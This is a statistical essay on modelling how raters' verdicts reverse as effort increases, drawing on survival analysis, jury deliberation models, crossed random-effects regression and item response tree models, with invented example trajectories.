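According to *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016), some justices had absorbed a norm that a justice who lost at conference should go along with the majority. Under such a norm, the hazard of reversal is much higher for a minority vote than for a majority vote. In *Voting Fluidity and the Attitudinal Model of Supreme Court Decision Making* (1991), Hagle and Spaeth analyzed 1,793 cases from the later Warren Court but left out those where a justice moved from dissent to the majority. This exclusion is a reasonable way to narrow a question, but a switching rate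 from their data would omit the kind of switch that the Hughes Court norm encouraged.

In *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court*, Maltzman and Wahlbeck (1996) used logistic regression on votes from 1969 to 1985 to study why justices switched. They concluded that justices did so mainly for strategic policy reasons, and only in limited instances because of uncertainty or institutional pressure. If they're right, we can learn little from most of these switches about how further thought affects a verdict, since a justice can change a vote to influence the written opinion without changing their view of the case.

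The design also can't show how the hazard changes between votes, even if every switch came from reflection. Each justice has two recorded votes per case, which give one transition probability in each direction. If 10 percent of votes change between conference and announcement, the hazard might have been high in the first week and then fallen to zero, or it might have been zero until the opinions circulated. To estimate a hazard curve, a study needs at least three recorded votes per justice in each case, and preferably more.

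### Total effort and effort since the last reversal

When a verdict can reverse repeatedly, it is natural to measure time either from the start of the work or from the most recent reversal. The second measure shows how long the rater has held the current verdict.

Suppose the hazard is 30 percent at the first step, 15 percent at the second and 5 percent from the third onward, and a rater reverses at the third step. If the hazard depends on total effort, the chance of another reversal at the fourth step is 5 percent. If it depends on effort since the last reversal, the chance is 30 percent, the same as for the original verdict at the first step. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a verdict that has just changed.

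The two clocks, total effort and effort since the last reversal, give the same reading until the first reversal, so data on first reversals can't show which one better predicts reversals. The analyst needs trajectories that continue after a reversal, and enough of them to compare newly changed verdicts with long-held ones at the same total effort.

Peña describes the same choice for machines. A "minimal" repair returns a machine to the condition it was in just before it failed, so its age carries on from there. A "perfect" repair makes it as good as new. The general model allows anything in between, and even repairs that leave the machine effectively older than before. It calls the resulting clock the effective age. In simplified form, the hazard for one unit is a product:

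hazard = *Z* × *λ*(effective age) × *α*^*k* × (effect of measured characteristics)

Here *λ* is a baseline hazard, *k* is the number of past events, and *Z* is a random effect for the unit. Each past event cuts the hazard by a fifth if *α* is 0.8 and raises it by a fifth if *α* is 1.2. Peña suggests that *α* below 1 suits software debugging, presumably because each bug found leaves fewer to find. Some reversals may work the same way, since a rater who corrects a misread clause has one fewer mistake left to correct. Other reversals may only show that the item is close to the rater's boundary, in which case a trajectory with many past reversals is likely to have more. In the model, *Z* accounts for that second pattern, but separating *Z* from *α* requires many trajectories with several reversals each.

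Averaging the completed gaps between reversals, instead of fitting a model, makes verdicts look much less stable than they are, because long gaps are the most likely to be unfinished when observation ends. The invented data contain four completed gaps: two steps for P3, one and one for P4, and two for Q4. Their average is 1.5 steps, which suggests that a verdict that has reversed once will soon reverse again. But all five trajectories that reversed also end with an unfinished gap, during which the rater still held the latest verdict. P2's lasted four steps and Q3's lasted three. Peña notes that a finite observation period always leaves an unfinished gap like this. When all the gaps are counted, there were four repeat reversals in 16 steps, or one in every four steps.

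### Do jurors become more stubborn?

The clearest attempt to fit a hazard that falls with time since the last change is a model of juries. In *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019) proposed that jurors grow more resistant to changing an opinion the longer they have held it, which they call increasing stubbornness. Their cleaned data covered 1,158 trials from Multnomah County, Oregon, and 2,117 from San Francisco County, California. The data included each jury's final vote and deliberation time, but not individual jurors' opinions during deliberation.

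They therefore worked backward. Their simulated jurors start with random opinions, and in each simulated minute the model does three things:

1. It picks one juror at random, who reconsiders with probability 1 − *s*. The stubbornness *s* rises with the time the juror has held the current opinion.
2. A juror who reconsiders adopts the majority opinion with probability *p* and the minority opinion otherwise.
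3. The jury stops with a probability that depends on how the vote is split.

Stubbornness rises more slowly while the split is too even for a verdict. The researchers ran 160,000 simulations for each set of parameter values and chose the set that best reproduced the real combinations of final vote and deliberation time.

We can use these rules to work out a reversal hazard for one juror. *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives the parameter estimates. For twelve-person civil juries in Oregon, *p* was 0.873 and stubbornness rose by 0.07 a minute. Suppose the jury is split nine to three. A juror in the minority who has just formed an opinion has a one in twelve chance of being selected, a 93 percent chance of reconsidering if selected, and then an 87.3 percent chance of joining the majority, so the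 hazard is 6.8 percent a minute. After ten minutes with the same opinion, it falls to 1.7 percent. For a juror in the majority, the hazard falls from 1.0 percent to 0.2 percent over the same ten minutes.

The model fits better than its three main alternatives, even though the researchers gave those alternatives part of the real data. Two of them shuffle jurors' votes at random, one across all trials and the other separately within trials with a majority for the plaintiff and within the rest. In the third, each juror takes an independent amount of time to reach a fixed decision. On a group of long California trials, however, the second shuffling model fit better than any model with influence between jurors. Removing either the pull of the majority or the growing stubbornness from the full model made its fit significantly worse. But most of the data still differed significantly from the full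 model, as the researchers acknowledge.

The comparison supports a falling hazard less strongly than it appears to. In the version without stubbornness, jurors reconsidered every time the model picked them. Burghardt and colleagues left out a version with constant stubbornness because they thought it would mostly change the speed of the process. The results are therefore evidence that jurors resist change, but weaker evidence that their resistance grows. The model also treats all jurors as alike, and a mixture of firm and changeable jurors could produce a falling hazard without anyone becoming more stubborn.

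The estimates are hard to take literally. In Oregon's twelve-person juries, stubbornness grows by 0.07 a minute and reaches 1 after about 14 minutes, after which a juror can't change. (It grows more slowly in a deadlock, but that only delays this point.) For twelve-person California juries after trials of 6 to 10 hours, the estimate is 0.63 a minute, so jurors become immovable within a minute or two. For California's six-person juries, it is 0.042 a minute. This fifteenfold range suggests that the parameter is partly compensating for features the model omits.

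Final votes can also differ from what jurors privately believe. In the felony survey, Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". They counted 269 jurors, about 8 percent, who disagreed with the jury's verdict but went along with it. The model would treat each of those votes as the juror's opinion. Because jurors in the model respond to the majority, even a perfect fit wouldn't give the hazard for a rater working alone. Burghardt and colleagues recommend having several groups deliberate on the same material and collecting data on how opinions change over time. A verdict trajectory provides data of the second kind.

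### Whether the past matters

A simpler model makes the Markov assumption that the chance of a reversal depends only on the current verdict and effort level. It leaves out how long the rater has held that verdict and how many times they have reversed before. Under this model, a rater who has accepted an item at every level so far and one who has just switched to accept are equally likely to switch to reject at the next level.

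The direct test compares trajectories that have the same verdict at the same effort level but different histories. At 8 minutes, six invented trajectories have the verdict accept. P1, P2 and Q1 also accepted at 4 minutes, and none of them reverses at 16. P3, P4 and Q4 have just switched to accept, and one of them reverses at 16. With a few hundred trajectories in each group, a difference like this would be good evidence against the assumption that history doesn't matter. In a regression, the analyst can keep adding rows for each trajectory after its first reversal, include the current verdict and effort level, and then add the number of past reversals and the effort since the last one. History matters if the new terms improve the fit by more than chance would.

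Another test compares verdicts two steps apart. Suppose the hazard is 20 percent in both directions at every step. Under the Markov assumption, a verdict is the same after two steps if it never reverses or reverses twice, which has probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent. Now suppose half the trajectories never reverse and the other half reverse with probability 40 percent at each step. The average hazard is still 20 percent at each step, but 76 percent of verdicts are the same after two. Because the one-step hazards match, only the two-step comparison can show that the Markov assumption fails in the second case.

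A test can fail because raters grow more committed to a verdict, or because there are lasting differences between items, which need random effects. Recording errors can also cause a failure, because the false reversals they add come in quick pairs and make recently changed verdicts look unusually likely to reverse. The failure alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

### Effects that change with effort

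Most survival analyses summarize the effect of a characteristic as a single ratio. For example, long items might have twice the reversal hazard of short ones. Using a single ratio assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio is the same at every effort level. There are good reasons to expect this assumption to fail for verdicts.

Take two kinds of item. Some are misleading at first glance but clear on inspection, and others are simply borderline. Their hazards might look like this:

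| Level | Misleading items | Borderline items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 4 min | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 8 min | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 16 min | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 32 min | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25 |

The average hazard of a first reversal would be about 3.3 times as high for misleading items as for borderline ones in a study that stopped at 4 minutes, and about twice as high in a study that continued to 32 minutes. Both averages are correct, but neither describes the later levels, where borderline verdicts are more likely to reverse. Someone who used either average to choose which verdicts to recheck after 8 minutes would wrongly favor the misleading items.

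Differences in speed cause the same problem. Suppose one rater's hazard is 10 percent at 2 minutes, 30 percent at 4 and 10 percent at 8, because the rater usually notices the main difficulty in the item at about 4 minutes. A rater who works twice as fast notices it at 2. The faster rater's hazard is then three times as high at 2 minutes and perhaps a third as high at 4, though the two raters differ only in pace. Shifting the whole curve along the effort scale fits this case better than multiplying it by a constant. If each effort level allows twice as much time as the last, doubling the speed moves the curve exactly one level earlier.

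To check for either problem, the analyst can let the effect vary by level in the regression and see whether the fit improves. This test needs many reversals at the later levels, where there are often few. But it is easy to plot the two groups' hazards separately before reporting a ratio.

### What a table of reversals needs

Some researchers now count how often reasoning models' answers flip as the token budget rises. These counts are useful only if the reader can tell what qualifies as a flip. The eight invented trajectories give three different series, and a researcher could reasonably label any of them "flips" at a given level.

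| Starting level | Reversals at the next step | All later reversals, up to 32 min | Verdicts that differ from the 32-minute one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 min | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 min | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 min | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 min | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Simple arithmetic can rule some of these out. The count of all later reversals can never rise from one level to the next, because moving up a level can't add to the reversals still to come. The count for a single step and the count of differences from the final verdict can both rise, as they do here, but neither can exceed the number of items. The count of all later reversals can, and here it starts at nine with eight trajectories. So if a published series both rises with the budget and exceeds the number of items, it can't be any of the three, and it is worth checking for repeated runs or a mistake.

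The denominator matters just as much when answers flip between right and wrong. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from high effort to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it failed 8 of the 76 tasks it had previously passed (11 percent) and passed 5 of the 13 it had previously failed (38 percent). The result was a net loss of three tasks, even though a failure was more than three times as likely to become a success as a success was to become a failure. Chance could account for much of both figures.

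For each pair of adjacent effort levels, a usable table gives the number of items with each verdict at the lower level and how many of them changed by the higher one. These counts are enough to estimate a hazard in each direction, but not to estimate the hazard of a *first* reversal, test the Markov assumption, or choose between the two clocks, because all of those require knowing which items changed before. The simplest solution is to publish each rater's verdict on every item at every effort level. A study of 60 items at six effort levels has only 360 verdicts per rater, which fit easily in a small file.

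## Separating hard items from changeable raters

In the invented data, rater P reversed in 6 of 20 steps between effort levels and rater Q in 3 of 20, so P looks more changeable. But reversal rates differ even more between items than between raters.

| Reversals | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater P | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 20 |
| Rater Q | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 20 |
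| Both raters | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 40 |

The comparison between P and Q is fair because both judged all four items. If the researcher had given items 1 and 2 to P and items 3 and 4 to Q, P would have reversed once in 10 steps and Q three times. Q would have looked more changeable, even though P reversed at least as often as Q on every item.

### A regression with rater and item effects

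A regression can separate the two kinds of difference if it has a term for each rater and each item. It works with the log-odds of a reversal, which is the logarithm of the chance that the verdict reverses divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rater *r*, item *i* and effort level *j*:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *α*ⱼ + *u*ᵣ + *v*ᵢ + *w*ᵣᵢ

The effort-level term *α* gives the log-odds at level *j* for an average rater and an average item. The rater effect *u* shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every item the rater judges, and the item effect *v* does so for every rater who judges the item. The rater-by-item effect *w* applies only to one rater judging one item. For example, a question about tax law might puzzle every rater except a tax lawyer. The effects *u*, *v* and *w* are random and centered on zero, and the analyst estimates the spread of each.

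Suppose the hazard for an average rater and item is 20 percent, or odds of one to four. A rater effect of 0.69 doubles the odds and raises the hazard to 33 percent. If the item effect is also 0.69, the odds double again and the hazard is 50 percent. An item effect of −0.69 would cancel the rater effect and bring the hazard back to 20 percent.

This equation combines survival analysis and test theory. *Discrete-time Survival Analysis*, a note for test designers, points out that an ordinary discrete-time hazard regression is already a Rasch model, the standard model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability minus an item's difficulty. Its example is a 1993 analysis of when 3,941 special education teachers in Michigan left their jobs. Each year corresponds to a test item, and the model gives every teacher the same tendency to leave. Giving each person a separate effect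 instead requires only a small mathematical change.

In *IRTrees*, De Boeck and Partchev (2012) take that step for answers that people reach in stages, and show how to fit the model with general-purpose software. They recode each answer as a series of yes-or-no outcomes and treat the stages that a person never reached as missing. For a first reversal, this gives the familiar layout of one row per effort level. Their examples are tests and questionnaires, so using the method for reversals is an analogy. The software they use can't estimate a separate weight *w* for each item, so a changeable rater has to be more changeable by the same amount, in log-odds, on every item.

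The nearest worked example with real switches comes from hearing research. A sequence of tones can sound like one stream or two, and a listener's perception switches between them. *Sensory processing sensitivity is associated with state-dependent stabilization of perceptual organization* divides the time between switches into tenth-of-a-second steps and uses a mixed-effects regression to estimate the chance that the current perception ends at each step. That chance is effectively a reversal hazard. But the switches happen while someone listens, not because they put more effort into a judgment.

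### Why the effects are crossed

Many survival studies group their subjects in only one way, such as patients within hospitals. *FAQ Discrete Time Survival Multilevel*, from the statistics program Mplus, gives the hazard formula for this case, with one random effect for each group. If an analyst used it with raters as the groups, the model would not link P's trajectory on item 4 to Q's, even though both raters changed their verdict on that item more often than on any other.

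Raters and items are crossed because each trajectory belongs to one rater and one item, and neither is nested within the other. *Psycholinguistic features, design attributes, and respondent-reported cognition predict response time* explains the same choice for a health questionnaire with data from 577 people. Every participant answered every item, so there was no more reason to nest items within people than people within items. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) gives a general introduction with a worked example.

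In *Individual Mobility Across Clusters*, Cappelli examines what happens when a discrete-time survival analysis ignores crossed groups. The groups there are crossed because individuals move between them, as students do when they change schools. A verdict trajectory is simpler because its rater and item stay the same throughout.

An analyst who leaves a grouping out of the model may be far too confident in the results. According to *The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models*, such mistakes mainly affect the standard errors and the variance estimates. For instance, if two raters each judge 1,000 items, a regression that treats the 2,000 trajectories as independent could give a tiny margin of error for the average hazard, even though a third rater might be quite different.

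Researchers can treat items as random draws, even items they chose themselves, when they want to generalize beyond them. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives this reason for experiments on syllogisms, where researchers usually want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general, not only the ones in the experiment. The same applies to verdicts if the purpose is to predict how often they will reverse on new items. This requires the studied items to resemble the new ones. If the researcher picked them because they were controversial, the random effects describe controversial items.

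### Shrinkage

Item 4 reversed in half of its steps, but with only ten steps, part of that high rate is probably luck. A model with random effects accounts for this by combining each item's own record with the average for all items. Statisticians call this shrinkage because the estimates end up closer to the average than the raw rates are.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose the item effects have a variance of 0.6, and leave out the raters and effort levels for simplicity. The overall reversal rate is 22.5 percent, and the most probable hazard for each item is:

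| Item | Reversals | Raw rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 38% |

With more data, each item's estimate would be closer to its raw rate. If item 4 had reversed in 500 of 1,000 steps, its estimate would be 49.8 percent. Shrinkage is most useful for an item like item 1, because ten steps without a reversal are poor evidence that the hazard is zero. It also helps a researcher choose the least stable items to recheck, since some of the highest raw rates are probably high by chance.

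The amount of shrinkage depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, which is usually a bell curve. If the items fall into two groups, one stable and one unstable, assuming a bell curve pulls the estimates for both groups toward a middle where there may be no items. Muthen and Masyn (2005) describe an alternative for discrete-time survival data, in which individuals belong to hidden classes with different survival functions. The analyst estimates each class's size and hazards.

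### How to read the variance shares

The estimated variances measure how much of the variation in changeability comes from raters, items and rater-by-item pairs. Suppose they are 0.3, 1.2 and 0.5, respectively. Raters then account for 15 percent of the total variance of 2.0, items for 60 percent and pairs for 25 percent. A researcher with these results would do better to look for what is wrong with certain items than to retrain the raters.

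But some researchers also include the chance variation that remains when the hazard is known. In a logistic model, its variance is conventionally set to π²/3, or about 3.29. Including it raises the total to 5.29 and lowers the items' share from 60 percent to 23 percent, although the items have not changed. A published share therefore means little unless the reader knows what the total includes.

Hazards are easier to interpret than shares. If the average item has a hazard of 20 percent, an item one standard deviation above average has a hazard of 43 percent, and one a standard deviation below has 8 percent. For raters, the same comparison gives 30 percent and 13 percent.

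The shares also depend on which raters and items the study included. Adding obvious items would increase the item variance, and hiring raters from a single training program would probably reduce the rater variance. An item share of 60 percent doesn't mean that items cause 60 percent of reversals.

The share for pairs is particularly sensitive to the rest of the model. *Multidimensional latent space item response models* explains that what remains after the person and item effects depends on how much those effects can account for. If the analyst adds a term for tax expertise, some of what looked like a peculiarity of one rater and one item becomes a predictable difference. The most common choice, according to *Modeling cross-classified data with and without the crossed factors' random effects' interaction*, is to leave out the pair effect. The differences between pairs then remain in the data,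 and the analyst could mistake them for an effect of past reversals.

### Falling hazards without settling

Leaving out the random effects can make verdicts seem to become steadier when none has. Suppose half of all trajectories have a constant 40 percent chance of reversing at each step, and the other half have a constant 5 percent chance. The pooled hazard at the first step is 22.5 percent. It then falls because the changeable trajectories leave the risk set faster, so the steady ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

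| Step | Changeable share of the risk set | Pooled hazard of a first reversal | Pooled rate of all reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.185 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.120 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.098 | 0.225 |

The hazard of a first reversal falls by more than half in five steps only because the trajectories more prone to reversal tend to leave the pool earlier. A researcher who saw only that column could wrongly conclude that effort makes verdicts more stable. A flat curve could also hide verdicts that are becoming less stable, because the pooled hazard would stay at 0.225 at the second step only if the chance of a reversal rose by about a fifth in both groups.

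Data on first reversals alone cannot resolve this, however large the sample, if each trajectory comes from a different rater and a different item. A single group whose hazard really falls from 0.225 to 0.185 and then 0.150 would produce the same results as the mixture. Falling pooled hazards are therefore weak evidence that more effort makes verdicts more stable.

One solution, shown in the last column of the table, is to keep following trajectories after they reverse. The overall rate then stays at 22.5 percent because no individual hazard has changed. If effort made verdicts steadier, this rate would fall too. Repeated events also help identify the changeable trajectories directly. *Feed-Forward Panel Estimation for Discrete-time Survival Analysis of Recurrent Events with Frailty* (2024) models repeated events with a hidden multiplier for each individual, like the *Z* in Peña's model.

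The overall reversal rate can still fall even if raters aren't settling. Suppose accepts reverse 10 percent of the time, rejects reverse 30 percent of the time, and every trajectory starts as a reject. The rate is 30 percent at the first step and 24 percent at the second, and it approaches 15 percent as accepts become more common. The regression needs a term for the current verdict to rule this out.

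Another approach is to have many raters judge each item. If every item has a constant hazard, the effort-level terms should be roughly flat once the regression includes item effects. If they still fall, verdicts may be growing more stable with effort, or there may be remaining differences between rater-item pairs. An item whose verdict is unstable for one rater and stable for another still produces a mixture of hazards, even after the regression accounts for average differences between items.

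Random effects don't replace terms for the trajectory's own history, either. In *Modeling Intensive Polytomous Time-Series Eye-Tracking Data*, Cho, Brown-Schmidt and colleagues (2020) modeled where people look from moment to moment, with a trend over time and a dependence on the previous moment. In their simulations, leaving out the trend and the dependence biased the estimated effects of the experimental conditions. A verdict model could easily have the same problem. In principle, it can separate lasting differences between items from the effect of past reversals, because item differences affect the hazard from the first step, while past reversals can't affect it until one has happened.

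Effort may also settle some verdicts but not others. To allow for this, the analyst can give each item its own slope, which is the change in log-odds per doubling of effort. The average slope shows whether verdicts settle on the whole, and the spread of slopes shows how much the items differ. Estimating that spread takes more data than estimating the item effects alone, since it depends on how each item's reversals are distributed across the effort levels.

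### What a high item effect can mean

The item effect *v* measures only how often verdicts on an item reverse. Test designers would call the corresponding term difficulty, but a high *v* doesn't necessarily mean that an item is difficult, because its verdicts might reverse often for at least three reasons.

An item may be hard, meaning it has a right answer that takes work to find. Most reversals on a hard item go toward that answer, and few go back. An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading, perhaps because the instructions don't define a key term. Each rater may settle on a reading fairly soon, but different raters settle on different ones. Other items are clear but evenly balanced, so a small change in how the rater weighs the considerations is enough to change the verdict, and more work may only produce more changes.

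These items can look identical at first. Suppose that at each step, 45 percent of reject verdicts on one item change to accept and 5 percent of accept verdicts change to reject, while on another item 25 percent of each verdict change to the other. If half the raters start on each verdict, both items have a reversal rate of 25 percent at the first step. The first item's rate then approaches 9 percent as raters move to accept, while the second item's rate stays at 25 percent. Distinguishing the items requires a separate item effect for each direction.

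In the invented data, P ends on accept for item 3 and Q ends on reject, and neither changes after 8 minutes, so the item looks more ambiguous than hard. On item 4, both raters end on reject, but P is still changing verdicts at 16 minutes and Q at 32, as we might expect if the item is evenly balanced. With only two raters, these readings are little more than guesses. The distinction matters because more effort helps with hard items, clearer instructions help with ambiguous ones, and for balanced items it may be best to report that the verdict could go either way.

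The rater effect is also ambiguous, because a rater with a high *u* may be good at finding mistakes, careless, or prone to clicking the wrong button.

### A tree model of changed answers

The most relevant model with effects for both people and items comes from educational testing. *Modeling Answer Change Behavior* (Jeon, De Boeck and van der Linden, 2017) analyzed initial and final answers to items from a large-scale mathematics test, to study whether people benefit from changing their answers and to help detect cheating. An earlier model, in *Modeling Answer Changes on Test Items* (van der Linden and Jeon, 2012), was mainly meant to detect cheating by checking erasures on answer sheets for signs that, for example, a teacher had altered the sheets after the test.

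The 2017 model is an item response tree, which divides an answer into a series of decisions called nodes. At node 1, the initial answer is right or wrong. People who start wrong go to node 2 and people who start right go to node 3, and each of these nodes records whether the final answer is right. As Meiser and Reiber (2023), in *Item-Specific Factors in IRTree Models*, set it out, the chance of a right answer at any node is:

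P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is a latent trait, a characteristic of the person that the researcher infers from the answers. The difficulty *b* is the value of the trait at which the chance is 50 percent, and the discrimination *a* measures how steeply the chance rises with the trait. Each node has its own trait, and each item has its own difficulty and discrimination at every node. The model can therefore represent a person who is good at mathematics but poor at noticing mistakes. The predecessor described in NCME's *An Overview of Item Response Tree (IRTree) Models* could not, because it used the same trait at both stages.

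Multiplying along the branches gives the chance of each outcome. Suppose someone has a 70 percent chance of starting right on an item, a 30 percent chance of correcting a wrong answer, and a 95 percent chance of keeping a right one. The chance of starting wrong and finishing right is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, and the chance of the reverse is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percent. Reviewing the answer therefore raises the chance of finishing right from 70 percent to 75.5 percent.

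The tree can also describe verdicts that have no answer key if "right" is replaced with "accept" and "wrong" with "reject". Node 2 then gives the hazard of a reversal from reject to accept, and node 3 gives the chance that an accept survives. This coding captures every change because there are only two possible verdicts, whereas the original coding misses changes from one wrong answer to another. In an example from NCME, someone changes an answer from B to D when the correct answer is A, and the tree records it as wrong both times.

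As a model of effort, though, it includes only two recorded answers and doesn't measure the work between them. Test takers also choose whether to revisit an item, so someone who keeps an answer may have spent five minutes checking it or never looked at it again.

### The dispute over the second stage

When Jeon and colleagues fitted the tree, the difficulties were higher at node 2 than at node 3. Critics later argued that such a difference might not be a property of the items, because the people who reach a later node are not a random sample. Their explanation involves item-specific factors, such as having studied the relevant theorem last week, which make a person better or worse at one item than their general ability would suggest.

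A simplified example shows how this can distort the results. Suppose half of the test takers have high general ability and, independently, half know the topic of one item. The chance of answering that item correctly on the first try is 90 percent for people with both advantages, 50 percent for people with one, and 10 percent for people with neither. Everyone who gets it wrong tries again with the same chance as before.

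| | High general ability | Low general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 70% | 30% |
| Right at the second attempt, after a wrong first | 57% | 24% |
| Share of those with a wrong first answer who don't know the topic | 83% | 64% |

Neither the item nor anyone's chance of solving it changes between attempts, but the item looks harder at the second attempt, and the gap between the two ability groups narrows from 40 points to 32. Able people who get the first answer wrong are especially likely not to know the topic, so general ability is less of an advantage among those who try again. A tree model without item-specific factors would attribute both changes to the later node's difficulty and discrimination.

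Meiser and Reiber accept that this can happen but argue that item-specific factors aren't needed to explain the result of Jeon and colleagues. People whose first answer is wrong have lower general ability on average than people whose first answer is right. The original analysis set the average trait to zero at every node for technical reasons, so this difference between people had to appear as a difference in item difficulty. If the trait is higher by *δ* among people at node 3, then (*θ* + *δ*) − *b* = *θ* − (*b* − *δ*), and the items look easier by *δ*.

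They also argue that the problem doesn't affect every tree. In some questionnaire models, the first node represents whether a person agrees with a statement, and the later nodes represent how strongly they agree or disagree. An item-specific factor that increases agreement shouldn't consistently push people toward stronger answers. If a factor increased the strength of answers instead, the trait should matter less at the last node, but an earlier analysis of real ratings found that it mattered more.

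Jeon (2023), in *Explore Conditional Dependencies in Item Response Tree Data*, gives a broader explanation for the weaker discrimination that often appears at later nodes. Answers can remain related after the model has accounted for the traits, and an item-specific factor is only one possible reason. In *Rejoinder to Commentaries*, Lyu and Bolt (2023), two of the original critics, agree that item-specific factors are hard to demonstrate in real data, but they maintain that the main concern is that the parameters beyond the first node are ambiguous.

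The gap between nodes 2 and 3 may have a much simpler explanation. Someone who starts wrong has to change their answer to finish right, while someone who starts right only has to keep it. If nobody ever changed an answer, node 2 would look impossible and node 3 trivial, whatever anyone's ability.

For a study of verdicts, Lyu and Bolt's concern holds whichever explanation is correct. If most raters reject a poor item at once, the few who accept it are probably lenient or in a hurry, and the hazard from accept to reject for that item describes those few, not raters in general. De Boeck and Partchev's version of the tree estimates the correlation between a person's traits at different nodes, so it can allow for lenient raters also being more or less changeable, but it can't allow for a quirk of one rater on one item.

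### What a study needs to separate the effects

Eight trajectories are too few to establish any of this. If the nine reversals fell at random among the 40 steps, raters P and Q would differ by at least as much as they do about 45 percent of the time. The items would differ by at least as much as they do about 4 percent of the time, which suggests a real difference between items, but this calculation treats the steps in a trajectory as independent. Two or fewer reversals would fall in the last two steps of each trajectory about 20 percent of the time, so the apparent decline at high effort could also be due to chance.

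The variances are harder still to estimate. Even if the researcher knew each rater's true effect exactly and the effects followed a bell curve, a 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate with two raters. For the four items it would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times, and for 20 raters from 0.76 to 1.46 times. Real intervals are wider because the effects are uncertain. Recording more verdicts per trajectory doesn't solve this, since it adds no new raters or items.

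A good study therefore needs a reasonable number of raters and items, with several raters for each item and several items for each rater, but every rater doesn't need to judge every item. If 20 raters judged the same 60 items for 32 minutes each, every rater would work for 32 hours. With the same total effort, five raters could judge each of 240 items. The estimate of each item's effect would be less certain, but the study would cover four times as many items, which is usually better for estimating how much items vary.

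The raters' sets of items must overlap, directly or through a chain. If rater P judges items 1 and 2, Q judges items 2 and 3, and R judges items 3 and 4, the researcher can compare P with R through Q. If the sets are separate, a difference between two raters could always be due to their items. Assigning items at random makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out when each rater has only a few items. Letting raters choose their items is worse, because careful raters might choose the hard ones and so appear changeable.

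To estimate the rater-by-item effect well, a study should have the same rater judge the same item from the beginning more than once. The steps within a single trajectory give some information about the pair, but three reversals could come from an unstable pair or from one early reversal that made the next ones more likely. If a second trajectory is just as unstable before its first reversal, an unstable pair is the better explanation.

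Repeat ratings are hard to get from people, who may remember their earlier verdict, though a gap of several weeks should help. They are easy to get from AI models, but 20 runs of one model are repeats by a single rater, so they add nothing to the estimate of how much raters vary. Estimating that requires different models, and two versions of the same model may be too similar to count as independent raters.

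## The last reversal and the maximum budget

People who study changing verdicts often want to know how much effort a rater must spend before the verdict stops changing. For a single trajectory, this is the effort level of the last reversal, after which the verdict is settled, meaning that no amount of further effort would change it. A study with a maximum budget can't tell whether a reversal is the last, because the verdict might still change beyond the budget.

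When P3 switches to reject at 2 minutes, we know at once that this is its first reversal, but whether the switch back at 8 minutes is its last depends on every verdict that would follow. In probability theory, a stopping time is a time that an observer can recognize as it arrives. *Martingales et calcul stochastique* (2013), a set of lecture notes, shows that the first time a process reaches some set of values is a stopping time, but its last visit before a fixed date is not. For example, a gambler can't decide to play until the last round, before the hundredth, in which he will have at least 100 euros, because when that round comes, he doesn't know whether there will be another.

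Just as the gambler finds out at round 100, a researcher learns each trajectory's last *observed* reversal when the budget runs out. There is no fixed time by which the researcher learns the true last reversal. It is what *An essay on the general theory of stochastic processes* calls an honest time, which an observer can identify from the record so far once it has passed. We could read every last reversal off the table if we knew that no invented verdict would change after 32 minutes, but we can't establish that from the table itself.

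A larger budget can add a later reversal but can't remove one already recorded, so the last observed reversal can only move later. Here is where it falls, in minutes, for the five trajectories that reverse:

| Maximum budget | P2 | P3 | P4 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 8 min | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 min | 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32 min | 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 32 |

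Q4 appears to settle on accept at 8 minutes when the budget is 16 minutes, but it ends on reject when the budget is 32. *Survival Analysis Part I* points out that a censored time underestimates the true time to the event. That warning applies to the last reversal in every trajectory, including those with many recorded reversals.

### When verdicts never settle

To see how misleading the last observed reversal can be, suppose that no verdict ever settles. Reversals come at a constant rate *r* per unit of effort, whatever has happened before. This is a homogeneous Poisson process, which Peña defines by its gaps: they are independent and all follow the same exponential distribution. The chance of no reversal in a stretch of length *x* is then

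P(no reversal in *x*) = exp(−*rx*)

If *r* is 0.2, or one reversal every five units on average, and the budget *B* is 10, then the final quarter of the budget is 2.5 units long. The chance that it contains no reversal is exp(−0.5), or 61 percent. A researcher could easily take the trajectories with no reversal in that quarter for settled, even though all of them will reverse again after the budget ends.

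The same formula gives the average last observed reversal. If a trajectory with no reversals counts as zero, the quiet stretch at the end has length *B* minus the last observed reversal. Its average is the sum, over all lengths up to *B*, of the chance that the stretch is at least that long:

∫₀ᴮ exp(−*rx*) d*x* = (1 − exp(−*rB*)) / *r*

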